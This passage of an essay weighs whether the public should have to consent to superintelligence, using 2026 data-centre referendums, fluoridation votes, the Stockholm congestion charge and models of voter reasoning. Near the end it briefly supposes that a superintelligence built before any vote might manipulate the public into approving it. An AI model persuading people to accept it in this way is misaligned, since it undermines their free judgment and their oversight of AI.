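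Harwood's data centre should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times the town's total for 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. Mark Kerkvliet, a resident of forty years, came to support the project after the electricity cooperative told him that bills would not go up. He said he didn't like data centres or AI, but that the project was good for the town. So money can sometimes buy consent, if people can check the figures with someone they trust. Kerkvliet accepted a local benefit unrelated to what the computers would be used for, and a company can offer that kind of benefit before AI has cured any disease.

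It would be much harder to win consent to superintelligence this way, because the main benefit would have to come from the machine itself, and nobody can demonstrate that before it is built. Dean Ball made the same complaint about evidence of safety. If weaker AI cured a disease, that could persuade some people, but a sceptic could take it as a reason to stop at weaker AI. The public is also free to remain unconvinced. If a company can't show people why they should want its product, it isn't obviously the public's job to solve that problem.

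### Who gains from local control

Politicians of both parties have promised to leave the decision to local communities, including both main candidates for governor of Wisconsin, neither of whom supported a moratorium. An essay in Salon argues that local control favours the companies, because in practice the decision falls to councils and zoning boards that are short of money and no match for a trillion-dollar corporation. Federal aid fell from 15% to 25% of municipal revenue in the late 1970s to about 3% by the 2000s, so local governments find it hard to turn away a large new taxpayer.

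In August, the city council of Marietta, Georgia, approved a data centre by five votes to two while a crowd chanted against it. In Fort Worth, Texas, the mayor and eight council members accepted a total of $46,000 from the chief executive of a company building a data centre. In Osawatomie, Kansas, the planning commission advanced a project by five votes to three despite months of protest, which Weakley reports in *Osawatomie residents continue to speak out against hyperscale data center*. City leaders there expect the project to generate about $1.3 billion in state and local taxes over 15 years.

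The loudest people at a public meeting may not represent the town, as the housing evidence shows. But the companies lost nearly every time the decision went to the ballot in November, which makes it hard to argue that the protesters were usually a noisy minority. The councils may still have been right, since councillors may understand a tax agreement better than their critics do.

So a great deal depends on who decides whether to hold a vote. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition lacked legal descriptions of the land. Judges elsewhere have helped petitioners. One ruling led to a vote on a ten-year ban in Edgerton, Kansas, due in spring 2027, according to KSHB 41's *Edgerton voters to weigh in on 10-year data center ban*.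 Another allowed a vote in Coweta County, Georgia, on 12 January, which could affect a proposed project there, according to WSB Radio's *Special election set for voters to decide on $17 billion Coweta County*.

Competition between towns also helps the companies. Harwood's mayor says he signed the non-disclosure agreement because the project would otherwise have gone to neighbouring Fargo, and Harwood would have got none of the tax revenue. Two towns might both prefer no data centre in the area, yet each has a reason to accept one if it expects the other to. A regional vote would let them refuse together.

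### What the votes say about superintelligence

The votes were on land, electricity and public money, and people's views on those can differ from their views on AI. Kerkvliet, for example, disliked AI but supported the data centre. The 40 wins out of 41 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how Americans would vote on superintelligence.

Attitudes to AI did play some part. In CBS News' exit poll, most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and this group opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But the poll can't show which opinion came first, since people might turn against AI because of a data centre near them.

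The votes are better evidence on the charge of status quo bias. The two electorates that sided with a developer, Harwood and Clarksville, both already had a data centre under construction. That fits the critics' claim that people reject what is new and accept what is there. It also fits a more sensible explanation, that a town may as well collect the taxes once a project is going ahead anyway. Vineland is a counterexample, because living beside a working data centre has made some of its residents angrier.

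A town vote also applies only within the town. Urbana can keep out the noise of a data centre, but its vote can't protect residents from a superintelligence that a company builds in Texas.

### Could local refusals add up to a national one?

If towns refused so many data centres over noise or water use that the United States had too few to train the next generation of AI, the country would have limited AI without any electorate having voted on whether to do so. This would be a strange kind of vetocracy, in which democratic local vetoes accidentally produced a national limit on AI.

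It is not clear that local opposition is stopping much data centre construction. Heatmap counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that have blocked or restricted data centres, according to The New Republic, and estimates that local opposition has led to the cancellation of over $260 billion in projects, according to Xataka. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that 300 or more local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. This may be partly because many cancelled projects were never likely to be built. The Economist's *The war on data centres is a bit fake* argues that developers exaggerate their plans and politicians exaggerate their opposition. It describes a huge project in Utah, announced by the television investor Kevin O'Leary, that one analyst had dismissed as "vapourware".

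Data-centre companies also have an advantage because they need only one town to say yes, whereas a single refusal can stop an apartment block. If each town had a 40 in 41 chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one of a hundred towns would agree. Real towns copy their neighbours, which lowers the odds, and the company also needs land and power in the right place. But a single site can be very large. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts at one planned campus in Ohio, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, and 21 communities in that state voted for limits.

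Local bans are more likely to move data centres elsewhere and raise their cost than to stop AI. They may even help companies that already have computing power, contrary to the aims of people voting against Big Tech. National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable and command higher rents as new ones become harder to build.

States could do much more. New York's governor has ordered a one-year ban on large data centres, PBS reports, and the governor-elect of Texas wants an immediate moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. A proposed statewide limit of 25 megawatts in Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return. If enough states acted, their decisions would at least match the scale of the effects. But they would still be decisions about electricity and land, and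 a 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data centre that trains superintelligence and one that streams films.

Local approvals of data centres add up to national policy just as refusals do. Callaway County and Marietta were deciding about their own land and taxes, and neither council asked its residents whether the country should build more powerful AI. A critic who objects to hundreds of towns setting national policy by refusing data centres should be equally uneasy when they set it by approving them.

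## Water fluoridation: popular votes against expert advice

Fluoridation means adding a small amount of fluoride to a public water supply to reduce tooth decay. Most American dental and medical associations have supported it since the 1950s, but American towns have turned it down in hundreds of referendums. These towns voted against a scientific consensus in favour of fluoridation, whereas there was no scientific consensus on data centres when towns voted on them in 2026. Some political scientists concluded from the fluoridation results that voters should not decide such questions.

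### From Grand Rapids to the ballot

Grand Rapids, Michigan, began the first fluoridation trial on 25 January 1945. Residents had complained of skin rashes and weight gain earlier that month, before anyone had added the fluoride, according to Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore's review of research on fluoridation campaigns for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Nearby Muskegon was the untreated comparison. According to American City & County's *Fluoride*, the city gave up that role six years into the study so that its own residents could have the same benefits.

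By then the U.S. Public Health Service had endorsed fluoridation, in June 1950, according to *Kingston, NY Helped Prove Fluoride Works. So Why Don’t We Use It?*, Kingston Creative's history of a second trial in New York State. Early studies, published between 1956 and 1979, found 50% to 70% less decay in the permanent teeth of children in fluoridated towns. Fluoridated water was also cheap, and it reached children whose parents never took them to a dentist.

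States and towns decided whether to fluoridate. Often a council voted for fluoride and opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, or nervous council members called one themselves. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that Massachusetts had joined Maine and Nebraska in requiring a referendum before a town could begin or end fluoridation. That rule protects whatever a town already does, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would require public approval only for going ahead with development.

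Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, sorts the opponents' case into three claims: the benefits were exaggerated, fluoride harmed some people, and putting it in everyone's water was compulsory medication. Some campaigners went much further and called fluoridation a communist plot.

### Seven hundred cities

Crain, Katz and Rosenthal (1969), in *The Politics of Community Conflict*, studied how more than 700 cities had dealt with fluoridation. As Martin summarises their results, adoption depended heavily on the form of government. Cities run by party politicians, where residents had few chances to intervene, were the most likely to fluoridate. Cities with non-partisan institutions gave residents more say and so were more likely to hold a referendum, and fluoridation lost most referendums. Crain and his colleagues concluded that "broad popular participation ... spells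 defeat to fluoridation."

The figures that Chadwick and colleagues collected, partly from later decades, show a similar gap:

| Period | Referendums that approved fluoridation | Councils and officials that approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1967 | 41% of 1,009 | No figure |
| 1980–1988 | 36% of 150 | About 75% |
| 1989–1994 | 59% of 32 | No figure |
| 2000 elections | 9 of 23 | 10 of 11 |

The gap probably overstates how much more hostile voters were than officials, because referendums were more likely in towns where fluoride already faced opposition. A council that expected no trouble could approve fluoride without a referendum.

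Ignorance doesn't explain the pattern well either. Better-educated people tended to favour fluoridation in surveys, but Crain and Rosenthal found that middle-class cities adopted it less often than poorer or very rich ones. They argued that middle-class residents were easier to mobilise and that their cities had more open local governments, with weaker parties and more cautious politicians.

Martin adds a counterexample from Europe. In most of Europe, officials made the decision, often nationally and without a referendum, and they mostly rejected fluoridation or ended it. Denmark's environment minister said that questions about health and the environment were unresolved and hardly could be resolved. Europe had far less fluoridated water than America, when it should have had more if voters were the main obstacle.

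### How a majority disappeared

Polls taken before a campaign often showed a large majority for fluoridation, but by polling day that majority was gone. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky blamed confusion among voters, who heard from two sets of apparent experts and couldn't tell the American Dental Association from a much less authoritative body with a respectable name. Since they couldn't judge who was right, they voted no because it looked safer.

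But opponents tried to create doubt in many towns and succeeded in only some of them. A later explanation, which Chadwick and colleagues call the community conflict model, focuses on local leaders. A health group persuades the council to act, and newcomers to politics who see fluoride as a threat to their values organise against it. The campaign becomes unpleasant, and the mayor and other prominent supporters stop talking about it. Voters take their silence as a sign that something is wrong with the proposal. Crain and his colleagues found that towns were more likely to approve fluoride when the mayor and civic organisations backed it, which fits this account.

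Under both explanations, some voters could have understood the argument and still disagreed. Martin imagines a voter who accepts that fluoride probably helps but would rather forgo the benefit than impose a slight risk on everyone, especially when parents can buy fluoride tablets. Martin, who criticized how sociologists studied the dispute, may give the scientists who opposed fluoridation more credit than they deserved, but his point about the tablets doesn't depend on their being right.

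### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter. His theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that everyone votes independently, and that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and a very large group is almost certain to reach the correct answer. Adding voters has the opposite effect if *p* is below one half.

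For 1,001 voters, the chance of a correct majority is the chance that at least 501 of them are right:

P = Σ C(1001, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 501 to 1001

Here C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, about 510 will be right on average, with a typical variation of 16 either way. The correct side falls short of the 501 votes needed for a majority about a quarter of the time.

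| Independent voters | Majority right if each is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

The table contains the best version of the argument against uninformed majorities. If a campaign of scare stories leaves each voter even very slightly worse than a coin toss, a large electorate will almost always get the answer wrong. A panel of eleven independent specialists who are each right 80% of the time would reach the correct answer about 99% of the time.

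However, voters in one town read the same newspaper and hear the same rumours. Suppose 1,001 voters follow eleven local leaders, 91 to each leader, and each leader is right 51% of the time. The town then has eleven independent votes instead of 1,001, and the majority's chance of being right falls from 74% to about 53%.

Shared misinformation can do more damage than that. Suppose voters are normally right 55% of the time, but in three elections out of ten a frightening false claim spreads and lowers everyone's chance to 45%. Each voter is then right 52% of the time on average, and a majority of 1,001 independent voters with that average would be right about 90% of the time. But the false claim affects all the voters in the same election, so the majority is nearly always wrong when it spreads and nearly always right otherwise. Overall, the majority is right about 70% of the time, and adding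 more voters wouldn't help.

Some evidence suggests that understanding health information affects how people vote on fluoridation. *Referendum opposition to fluoridation and health literacy* (Curiel, Slade and colleagues, 2019) compared 905 voting precincts in San Antonio, Wichita and Portland. Precincts with higher health literacy gave fluoride more support, according to Campaign for Dental Health's *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda*. That fits Sapolsky's theory, but precinct averages can't show how individuals voted, and people with more health literacy may differ in other ways, such as trusting doctors more.

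Experts aren't independent of one another either. If a dozen health associations endorse fluoride after reading the same few trials, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twelve separate investigations would be. Martin cites a 1960 book in which the critic Sutton found methodological weaknesses in all the classic North American trials. Martin says no social scientist writing about the controversy had cited the book.

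Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether fluoride reduces tooth decay. Whether a town should treat everyone's water for the sake of children's teeth depends partly on what people owe one another, and that question may have no correct answer.

### Portland says no again

Voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation in 1956 and 1962. They approved it in 1978, after a campaign that featured the city's basketball coach, but reversed the decision in 1980, before the city had added any fluoride. High Country News reports that the city council voted 5–0 in September 2012 to start fluoridation the following March. Opponents quickly collected enough signatures to put the decision to a popular vote.

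Portland voters rejected fluoridation on 21 May 2013 by 85,497 votes to 55,788, or 61% to 39%, according to Ballotpedia's *Portland Drinking Water Fluoridation, Measure 26-151 (May 2013)*. Mayor Charlie Hales, who had supported fluoridation, called the result disappointing but accepted it as the will of the voters, according to *Portland, Ore., rejecting water fluoridation* (Dubois, 2013).

Portland is a liberal city, and the Portland Mercury (2013) noted that every reputable public health agency considered fluoridation safe and effective. The vote is therefore a fair example of a majority overruling the experts. It also shows that a majority of voters can be a small part of the public. The water system served about 900,000 people, and fewer than one in ten of them voted no. Children, who had the most to gain, couldn't vote.

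### Calgary changes its mind

Calgary's voters rejected fluoride four times between 1957 and 1971, then approved it in 1989 and again in 1998, according to Global News. The city began adding it in 1991. In 2011 the city council stopped adding it after a long debate and a public hearing, but without another referendum. This time the elected representatives went against the health authorities, and they also overrode the two most recent votes.

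After the decision, researchers could compare Calgary with Edmonton, a city in the same province that kept its fluoride. In a survey of seven-year-olds in 2018 and 2019, about 65% of the Calgary children had decay in their baby teeth, compared with about 55% in Edmonton. *Equity in children's dental caries before and after cessation* compared Calgary pupils in 2009–10 and 2013–14, and found that differences in decay between insured and uninsured children, and between richer and poorer areas, were clearer after fluoridation ended. A later study, *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity*, found such inequalities in both cities, so fluoride had not removed them in Edmonton.

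Critics objected that one paper from the project had left out the 2009–10 survey. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2017) replied in *Fluoridation cessation* that the survey hadn't recorded individual tooth surfaces, which that paper analysed, and that they had covered the wider trends elsewhere. The cities may have differed in other ways that affect teeth, but the findings are good evidence that stopping fluoridation did some harm.

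In October 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters chose to bring fluoride back, and the council agreed a month later. The water plants needed new equipment and a new building, and ES&E Magazine's *Fluoride returns to Calgary’s taps, but court injunction looms* reports that the cost rose from C$10.1 million to C$28.1 million. The city restarted fluoridation on 30 June 2025, fourteen years after the council's decision to end it, and opponents were still trying to stop it in court.

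Other local politicians have found voters more favourable to fluoride than they expected. In Pinellas County, Florida, voters replaced two commissioners who had helped to end fluoridation with challengers who promised to restore it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country*. The village board of DeForest, Wisconsin, ended fluoridation in 2025 and then decided to bring it back. ADA News' *Wisconsin village votes to restore community water fluoridation* reports that residents had complained of having no voice in the decision to end it.

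Existing fluoridation programmes seem easier to defend than new ones are to start. Of 48 American communities where opponents challenged fluoridation in 2017, 39 kept it, according to Campaign for Dental Health's *How Common Is Fluoridation?* (2025). The group campaigns for fluoride, and its figures mix votes with decisions by officials. But the figures suggest that some people in the 1950s opposed fluoridation because it was new rather than because they objected to fluoride itself, as has happened with other technologies.

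### The experts' case has changed

The estimated benefit of fluoridated water is much smaller than it was in 1950. By 2001 the CDC put the reduction in decay at 18% to 40%, partly because people everywhere now use fluoride toothpaste and consume food and drinks made with fluoridated water. In October 2024 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, looked separately at studies done since 1975 and estimated that starting fluoridation spares the average child about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth, though it wasn't certain the benefit was that large.

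A small effect per child can still matter across a country. CareQuest Institute's *New Poll* cites a study estimating that ending fluoridation in the United States could lead to more than 25 million extra decayed teeth among children and $9.8 billion in costs. There are over 70 million American children, so the extra decay is roughly a third of a tooth per child, which is not far from Cochrane's figure.

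The argument about harm has also become more serious. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is linked to lower IQ in children. American authorities recommend 0.7 milligrams, and the programme said it had too little data to judge whether that level does any harm. ADA News' *Cities to vote for community water fluoridation* reports that some cities began to reconsider fluoridation after the findings.

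A federal judge in California, Edward Chen, went further that September. He found that 0.7 milligrams "poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children" and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond. National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* also quotes him as saying he had not concluded with certainty that fluoridated water was harmful. Under the law, he had to rule only on the risk. Regulators often want people's exposure to be a tenth or less of the lowest harmful dose, and 0.7 is nearly half of 1.5. So a judge and a dentist could accept the same studies and disagree about how wide the margin should be.

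The American Dental Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed their support for fluoridation after the report and the ruling, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2025 the sociologist John Robert Warren and his colleagues published a study of Americans who were in high school in 1980. Those who had grown up with the recommended level of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who hadn't. The study is evidence against a large harm at American doses, but it doesn't show that fluoride makes anyone smarter, because people who live in fluoridated places may differ in other ways.

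An appeals court threw out Chen's order on 21 May 2026 because he had refused to rule after the first trial and had waited for the toxicology report, against the wishes of both sides. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains that the appeals judges did not decide whether 0.7 milligrams is dangerous, and that Chen's court must now decide the case on the evidence from the first trial.

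Meanwhile, the EPA has begun its own review. Broze, in *MAHA Bait and Switch?*, quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., saying in January 2026 that fluoride can cause neurological harm and that its benefits come almost entirely from contact with the teeth rather than from swallowing it. The EPA has since published its method. According to WaterWorld's *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act*, the assessment will focus on children's brain development and on fluorosis, a discolouring and pitting of the enamel. It could lead the EPA to change the federal limit of 4 milligrams per litre.

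The current dispute over fluoridation shows that official experts in one decade can be more confident than their successors, and that a health secretary can side with people whom health officials used to dismiss. It doesn't vindicate the voters of the 1950s. Someone who voted no because she feared a communist plot, for example, had a reason unrelated to the later research on children's IQ.

### Two bans that nobody voted on

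In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed in May. Legislators passed both bans and governors signed them without a referendum, so neither shows how a popular vote would have gone.

The bans are examples of preemption, in which a higher level of government takes a decision away from a lower one. Utah's earlier law was close to the kind of rule the Statement's signatories want, since it generally required a local majority before a town could add fluoride. In 2023, voters in Brigham City, Utah, rejected a proposal to remove it. ADA News describes dentists campaigning to keep fluoride by going to council meetings for months and talking to patients about the measure at every visit. Two years later, the legislature's ban overrode the vote.

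In a poll by CareQuest, an oral health advocacy group, most opponents of fluoridation still thought that each community should decide for itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of Americans supported fluoridation, 22% opposed it and 34% had no opinion. A statewide ban prevents a town from fluoridating its water even if nearly all its residents want it to.

### Fluoride and superintelligence

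The fluoride referendums are, for now, poor evidence that the public would overrule the experts on AI. Voters who refused fluoride rejected the advice of nearly every health body in the country, but refusing superintelligence today would mean following the advice of Hinton, Bengio and many other scientists.

The fluoridation votes are much better evidence about what might happen if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, since voters would then be in much the same position as Portland's. The history of fluoridation suggests that some people who now say they would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe would turn against it during a campaign, even if the proof were sound. A few dissenting scientists would be enough to make the experts look divided, and confused voters could again vote no out of caution.

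The scientists who had reached the consensus would also have to decide whether to campaign for it. Martin describes the same difficulty for dentists, who wanted the public to see them as neutral experts but had to campaign politically to win. Neutrality would be even harder for an AI researcher who owned shares in the company seeking permission.

Voters approved fluoridation in 41% of the referendums between 1950 and 1967, and Calgary's voters approved it three times after rejecting it four times. A public consent requirement therefore doesn't guarantee refusal. It would probably delay some good decisions, and a supermajority rule would delay more.

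If a town wrongly rejects fluoridation, children lose some teeth to decay, though parents can make up for part of the lost protection with fluoride toothpaste. If a town adopts fluoridation and regrets it, it can stop the next day. That option matters because experts are still revising their views after eighty years of use. Both kinds of mistake might be harder to correct with superintelligence.

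## Technologies the public first disliked and later accepted

American voters often rejected water fluoridation when it was new, but towns that already had it mostly kept it when opponents challenged it. Some critics of the Statement on Superintelligence think nearly every invention has the same history, and that none could win a vote before anyone had used it.

A reader of thezvi made the bluntest version of this claim, asking whether any technology had ever met the Statement's criteria and counting every moral panic as proof that a technology lacked public buy-in. But bishops and newspaper editors can panic about a technology that most people want.

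The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a more careful position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, because societies learn which ones are dangerous largely by trial and error. He makes an exception when someone has a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. The signatories believe they have such a case, so his principle doesn't settle the argument over superintelligence. The blunter claim is easier to test, because pollsters asked the public about several inventions when they were new.

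### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. A month later, 60% of Americans favoured IVF, and 53% said they would try it if they couldn't have a child, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*.

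The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show how many people changed their minds. Someone could think a treatment offends God and still want her neighbours to have it. The Conversation argues that press coverage and the reaction of anti-abortion groups made the public seem more hostile than it was. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* describes the first reaction as joy and objects that some people, faced with public opposition to cloning and "designer babies", are rewriting the history. The center campaigns for limits on genetic technology, so it has reasons to prefer this account, but the 1978 poll supports that account.

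Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reports that the American health secretary, Joseph Califano, appointed thirteen doctors, scientists and ethicists to review IVF research, hold hearings around the country and invite public comments. They found the research ethically acceptable, which opened the way to federal funding. Yet officials resisted much longer than the public did. Four decades later, according to The Conversation, federal money was still not available for this kind of work.

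Approval of IVF started high and has grown since. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In a May 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans said IVF was morally acceptable, Catholic Review reports.

Critics can fairly point out that the 1978 poll came after the birth of a healthy baby. A referendum in 1969 might have stopped the research that led to her birth.

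### Yes before the results

Some inventions had public support before anyone knew whether they worked. In 1954, American parents let about 1.8 million children take part in the trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Polio was paralysing thousands of children a year, and parents feared the disease more than the injection. The next spring, one manufacturer accidentally sold vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Vaccination resumed within weeks. Enrolling a child isn't the same as voting, and the figure leaves out parents who refused, but the response suggests that the American public did not reject everything new.

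In November 2004, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, including work on human embryos that the federal government had declined to fund. Opponents had serious moral objections, and embryonic stem cells had not yet cured any known patient. The research was already legal in California, and voters agreed to pay for it as well.

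These cases refute the claim that no innovation could win public consent. They don't show that superintelligence would, since the vaccine and the stem cells were both aimed at diseases people already dreaded. AI companies also promise cures, but many voters would weigh those cures against a danger from the product itself.

### The Moon landing

At the time, most Americans didn't want to pay for the Apollo programme, which put the first people on the Moon in July 1969, but they now remember it as a national triumph. Shortly after President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, Gallup found 33% in favour and 58% against, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects the polls that followed. When pollsters asked "Would you favor or oppose US government spending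 to send astronauts to the Moon?", more than half were in favour only once in the 1960s, in October 1965.

In the month of the landing, 53% thought Apollo was worth its cost. By the following April the glow had faded. The New Atlantis reports that a Harris poll asked whether the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 56% said no. Approval recovered over the following decades, as polls in Gallup, Scientific American and Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon* show:

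| Year | What the pollsters asked about | Positive answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Doing everything to reach the Moon first, regardless of cost | 39% | Gallup |
| 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% | Launius |
| 1970 | Whether the landing was worth $4 billion a year | 39% | The New Atlantis |
| 1979 | Whether the space programme's benefits justified its costs | 41% | Gallup |
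| 1979 | Whether the Moon landing was worth the cost | 47% | Scientific American |
| 1989 | Whether the Moon landing was worth the cost | 77% | Scientific American |
| 1999 | Whether the space programme's benefits justified its costs | 55% | Gallup |
| 2026 | Whether the benefits of sending people into space are worth the costs | 62% | Edwards-Levy |

Question wording accounts for some of these differences. In a 2003 experiment that Edwards-Levy describes, support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". People also find it easier to approve of a programme that has already been paid for, and many of the 1999 respondents had been children during Apollo or not yet born.

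Public goodwill toward the Moon landing didn't extend to a Mars mission. Days after the landing, 53% of respondents told Gallup they opposed setting aside US money to put an astronaut on Mars, and 54% were opposed thirty years later.

Apollo would probably have lost a referendum in most years of the 1960s, which partly supports the critics. But Launius found that Americans wanted the money spent on things like job training and fighting pollution. That is a disagreement about priorities, and it doesn't imply fear of the technology.

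### Who fought margarine

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, examined several such disputes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), including one over margarine. American dairy farmers led the resistance because cheap margarine threatened their butter sales. Congress taxed margarine in 1886. Some states banned yellow margarine, and a few ordered sellers to dye it pink to put off buyers.

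Ohio's voters legalised yellow margarine by ballot initiative in 1949. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban until 1967. In Ohio it took a popular vote to end a restriction that suited the organised dairy industry, so resistance to margarine can't be equated with public resistance.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm charges drivers to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. Although the charge is a policy rather than a technology, it provides much better evidence about how public opinion changes than IVF or Apollo, because researchers asked residents nearly the same question six times in seven years.

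*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) explains how the city's congestion charge came about. Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised there would be no tolls. Afterwards, the small Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government, and the Social Democrats gave way. Opponents called for a referendum, confident they would win. The politicians agreed but scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial.

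The trial began that January. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. The surveys asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
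| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

In Stockholm's referendum, 53% voted to keep the congestion charge. A vote a year earlier would probably have gone against it by about two to one. Edinburgh voted on a proposed charge without trying it first, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* (Hårsman and Quigley, 2010) describes Stockholm as the only place where citizens had decided on road pricing after trying it.

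Even there, the result depended on who voted. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding referendums, and a majority of the combined votes opposed the charge. Eliasson warns against reading much into that total, because only municipalities where polls showed that most residents opposed the charge chose to vote.

### Why voters reject what they would later support

The economists Fernandez and Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that rational voters can reject a reform that most of them would support once they had it. Early hostility to a technology therefore need not come from ignorance or timidity.

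Imagine a hundred voters and a reform that will leave each of them either better or worse off by one unit. Forty already know that they will gain. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain and forty will lose, but none of them knows which group he is in. Each therefore expects

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, though it would have left sixty people better off and produced a total gain of 20. Everyone might even know beforehand that a majority would end up liking it. That knowledge wouldn't help, because each of the sixty is still more likely to lose than to gain.

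Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender.

Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake, in which voters approve a change that most of them later regret. Suppose ten voters know they will gain three units each. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain three and seventy will lose two thirds of a unit, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the ninety therefore expects a small gain of about 0.15, and all hundred vote yes, including the seventy who will lose.

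But voters are more likely to correct a mistaken yes than a mistaken no. Once a reform passes, people find out how they have fared, and the seventy can repeal it at the next vote. If a good reform is rejected, the sixty who refused it still don't know which of them would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Over many votes, people tend to repeal bad reforms but continue to reject the good ones they first turned down, which favors the status quo beyond its merits.

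This is a much better argument against public consent than the claim that people fear new things. But the correction isn't automatic, because people who have changed jobs to suit a reform may vote to keep it even if they would have been better off without it.

### Learning or getting used to it

Fernandez and Rodrik's theory doesn't explain the change of opinion in Stockholm very well. If residents had changed their minds because they learned who gained, support should have risen among the winners and stayed low among the losers, but Eliasson found that it rose in every group. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from a low of 15% to 53%. It more than tripled even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion.

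Many residents hardly noticed that they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. Eliasson suggests that people judge an unfamiliar policy by associating it with something they already have feelings about. At first, many drivers saw the charge as a tax or an attack on cars. Then it won a referendum, politicians promised the revenue to a new road, and it became an ordinary traffic rule. He adds that some people may have opposed first introducing the charge and then removing it simply because they dislike change.

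Later approval is good evidence that the earlier refusal was a mistake if people changed their minds because they learned how the policy affects them. It is much weaker evidence if they only grew used to the policy, because people can get used to bad policies too. In Stockholm, traffic measurements show that the congestion charge worked, whether or not residents noticed.

Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it afterwards, and he worries that this reasoning would excuse all sorts of paternalism. Stockholm's politicians had a partial defence, since residents could still vote the congestion charge down. An AI company that built superintelligence first and polled the public later would have a weaker defence, because the superintelligence might be extremely good at persuading people to approve of it.

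### When a yes cannot be undone

The argument for trying things out depends on being able to stop. Suppose a technology will bring either a gain of 1 a year or a loss of 3 a year for twenty years, with equal probability, and that one year's use will show which. If people can abandon it after that year, they expect

½ × 20 − ½ × 3 = 8.5

and they should try it. If they can't abandon it, they expect

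½ × 20 − ½ × 60 = −20

and they should refuse, though neither the technology nor the odds have changed.

The asymmetry that Fernandez and Rodrik found would not favour approving superintelligence, because people might be unable to reverse the decision if they learned it was a mistake. If they rejected it, they could vote again.

They would still need a reason to vote differently. Dean Ball complains that nobody can collect evidence about a machine that nobody may build, which is a version of Fernandez and Rodrik's point about a mistaken no. Whether his complaint is decisive depends on how much scientists can learn in other ways. If five years of research on weaker systems could settle the question in the example, waiting for the answer would be worth ½ × 15 = 7.5, nearly as much as a trial that people could end, which is the only kind that can help. If the research could settle nothing, waiting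 would be worth 0, which is still better than −20.

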